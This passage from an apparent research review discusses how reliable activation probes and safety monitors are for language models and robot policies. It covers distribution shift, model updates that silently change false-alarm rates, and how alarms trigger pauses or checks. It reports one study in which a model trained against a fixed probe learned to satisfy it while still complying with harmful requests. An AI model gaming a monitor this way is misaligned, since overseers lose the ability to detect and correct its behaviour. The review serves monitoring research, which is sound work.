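Recalibration can't restore a signal that no longer separates good runs from bad ones. When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera picture instead of covering part of it, their probe's AUC fell from 0.972 to 0.689. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that existing designs for misuse probes performed poorly on much longer inputs. New designs helped with length, but making probes broadly reliable also required more varied training data.

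Some probes hold up better when the prompts change. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a probe that detects when a language model mixes up items in its prompt. Without retraining, the probe still detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models when the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interfering material changed, and in five of the six when two of these changed at once.

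Updating the policy can also make a readout less accurate. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, kept probes fixed while changing two language models. Further training lowered the probes' AUC by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the training method. Storing the models' numbers less precisely to save memory did so in only 1 to 3 percent. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still there in a different form.

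A probe's false-alarm rate can change sharply after a model update even when its AUC barely moves, so checking the AUC isn't enough. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes for harmful requests to flag 1 percent of harmless ones, then replaced the language model with a later version. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, while the AUC changed by less than 0.006. This can happen because the AUC depends only on how the cases rank. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but more harmless cases cross the threshold.

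A drop in false alarms is harder to recognize as a problem than a rise. In the one comparison where false alarms fell sharply, detection also fell, from 73.8 to 36.5 percent, and an operator might have noticed only that the monitor was raising fewer alarms. Resetting the threshold with stored harmless requests brought the false-alarm rate back to its target.

Retesting a next-target readout after an update takes more work than retesting a readout that detects harmful requests. The requests keep their labels, but the updated robot may go for a different object in the same scene, so researchers would have to rerun the test scenes and record the new choices. A signal can also stop being informative if developers use it as a training target. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a language model learned to satisfy a fixed probe while still complying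 with harmful requests.

### Slowing down, asking or checking the movement

How reliable an alarm has to be depends on the response it triggers. In the example with 1,000 episodes, 67 alarms catch 18 wrong targets. If the response always prevents the harm, responding to every alarm is worthwhile as long as one accident is more than about 3.7 times as bad as one response. A two-second pause to avoid a broken glass easily meets that standard, but calling a technician may not.

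Slowing to half speed also doubles the time left before contact, so the monitor's network can run twice as many times. A computer agent can ask the user to confirm before it clicks "Delete". Podolinsky and colleagues show examples in which an alarm pauses the robot, a program nudges the gripper according to the predicted type of failure, and the policy then resumes. They don't measure how often this works. Park and colleagues' collision filter changes each movement as little as it can, and stops the arm only if no safe movement exists. The calculation takes 49 milliseconds, just within the 50 milliseconds between movements.

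Sometimes a warning doesn't need to identify the target. If the arm must never touch a particular glass, a program can calculate where the next action chunk will take the gripper and block any path that comes too close. This check needs no labelled episodes and still works after a policy update, as long as the movement commands still mean the same thing. Comparing the arm's movements with those of a successful run, as Darwish and colleagues did, can also reveal more general failures.

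A direct check of the planned movement works better when the danger is contact with a known object and the arm can stop before that movement ends. An internal signal is more useful when two objects are close together and only one is safe to pick up, or when stopping takes longer than the planned movement. A robot could also use both, slowing down when the internal signal points to the wrong object and stopping only when the planned movement would reach it. A false alarm would then delay the robot by a second or two, and the movement check could still stop the arm if the internal signal missed a wrong target.
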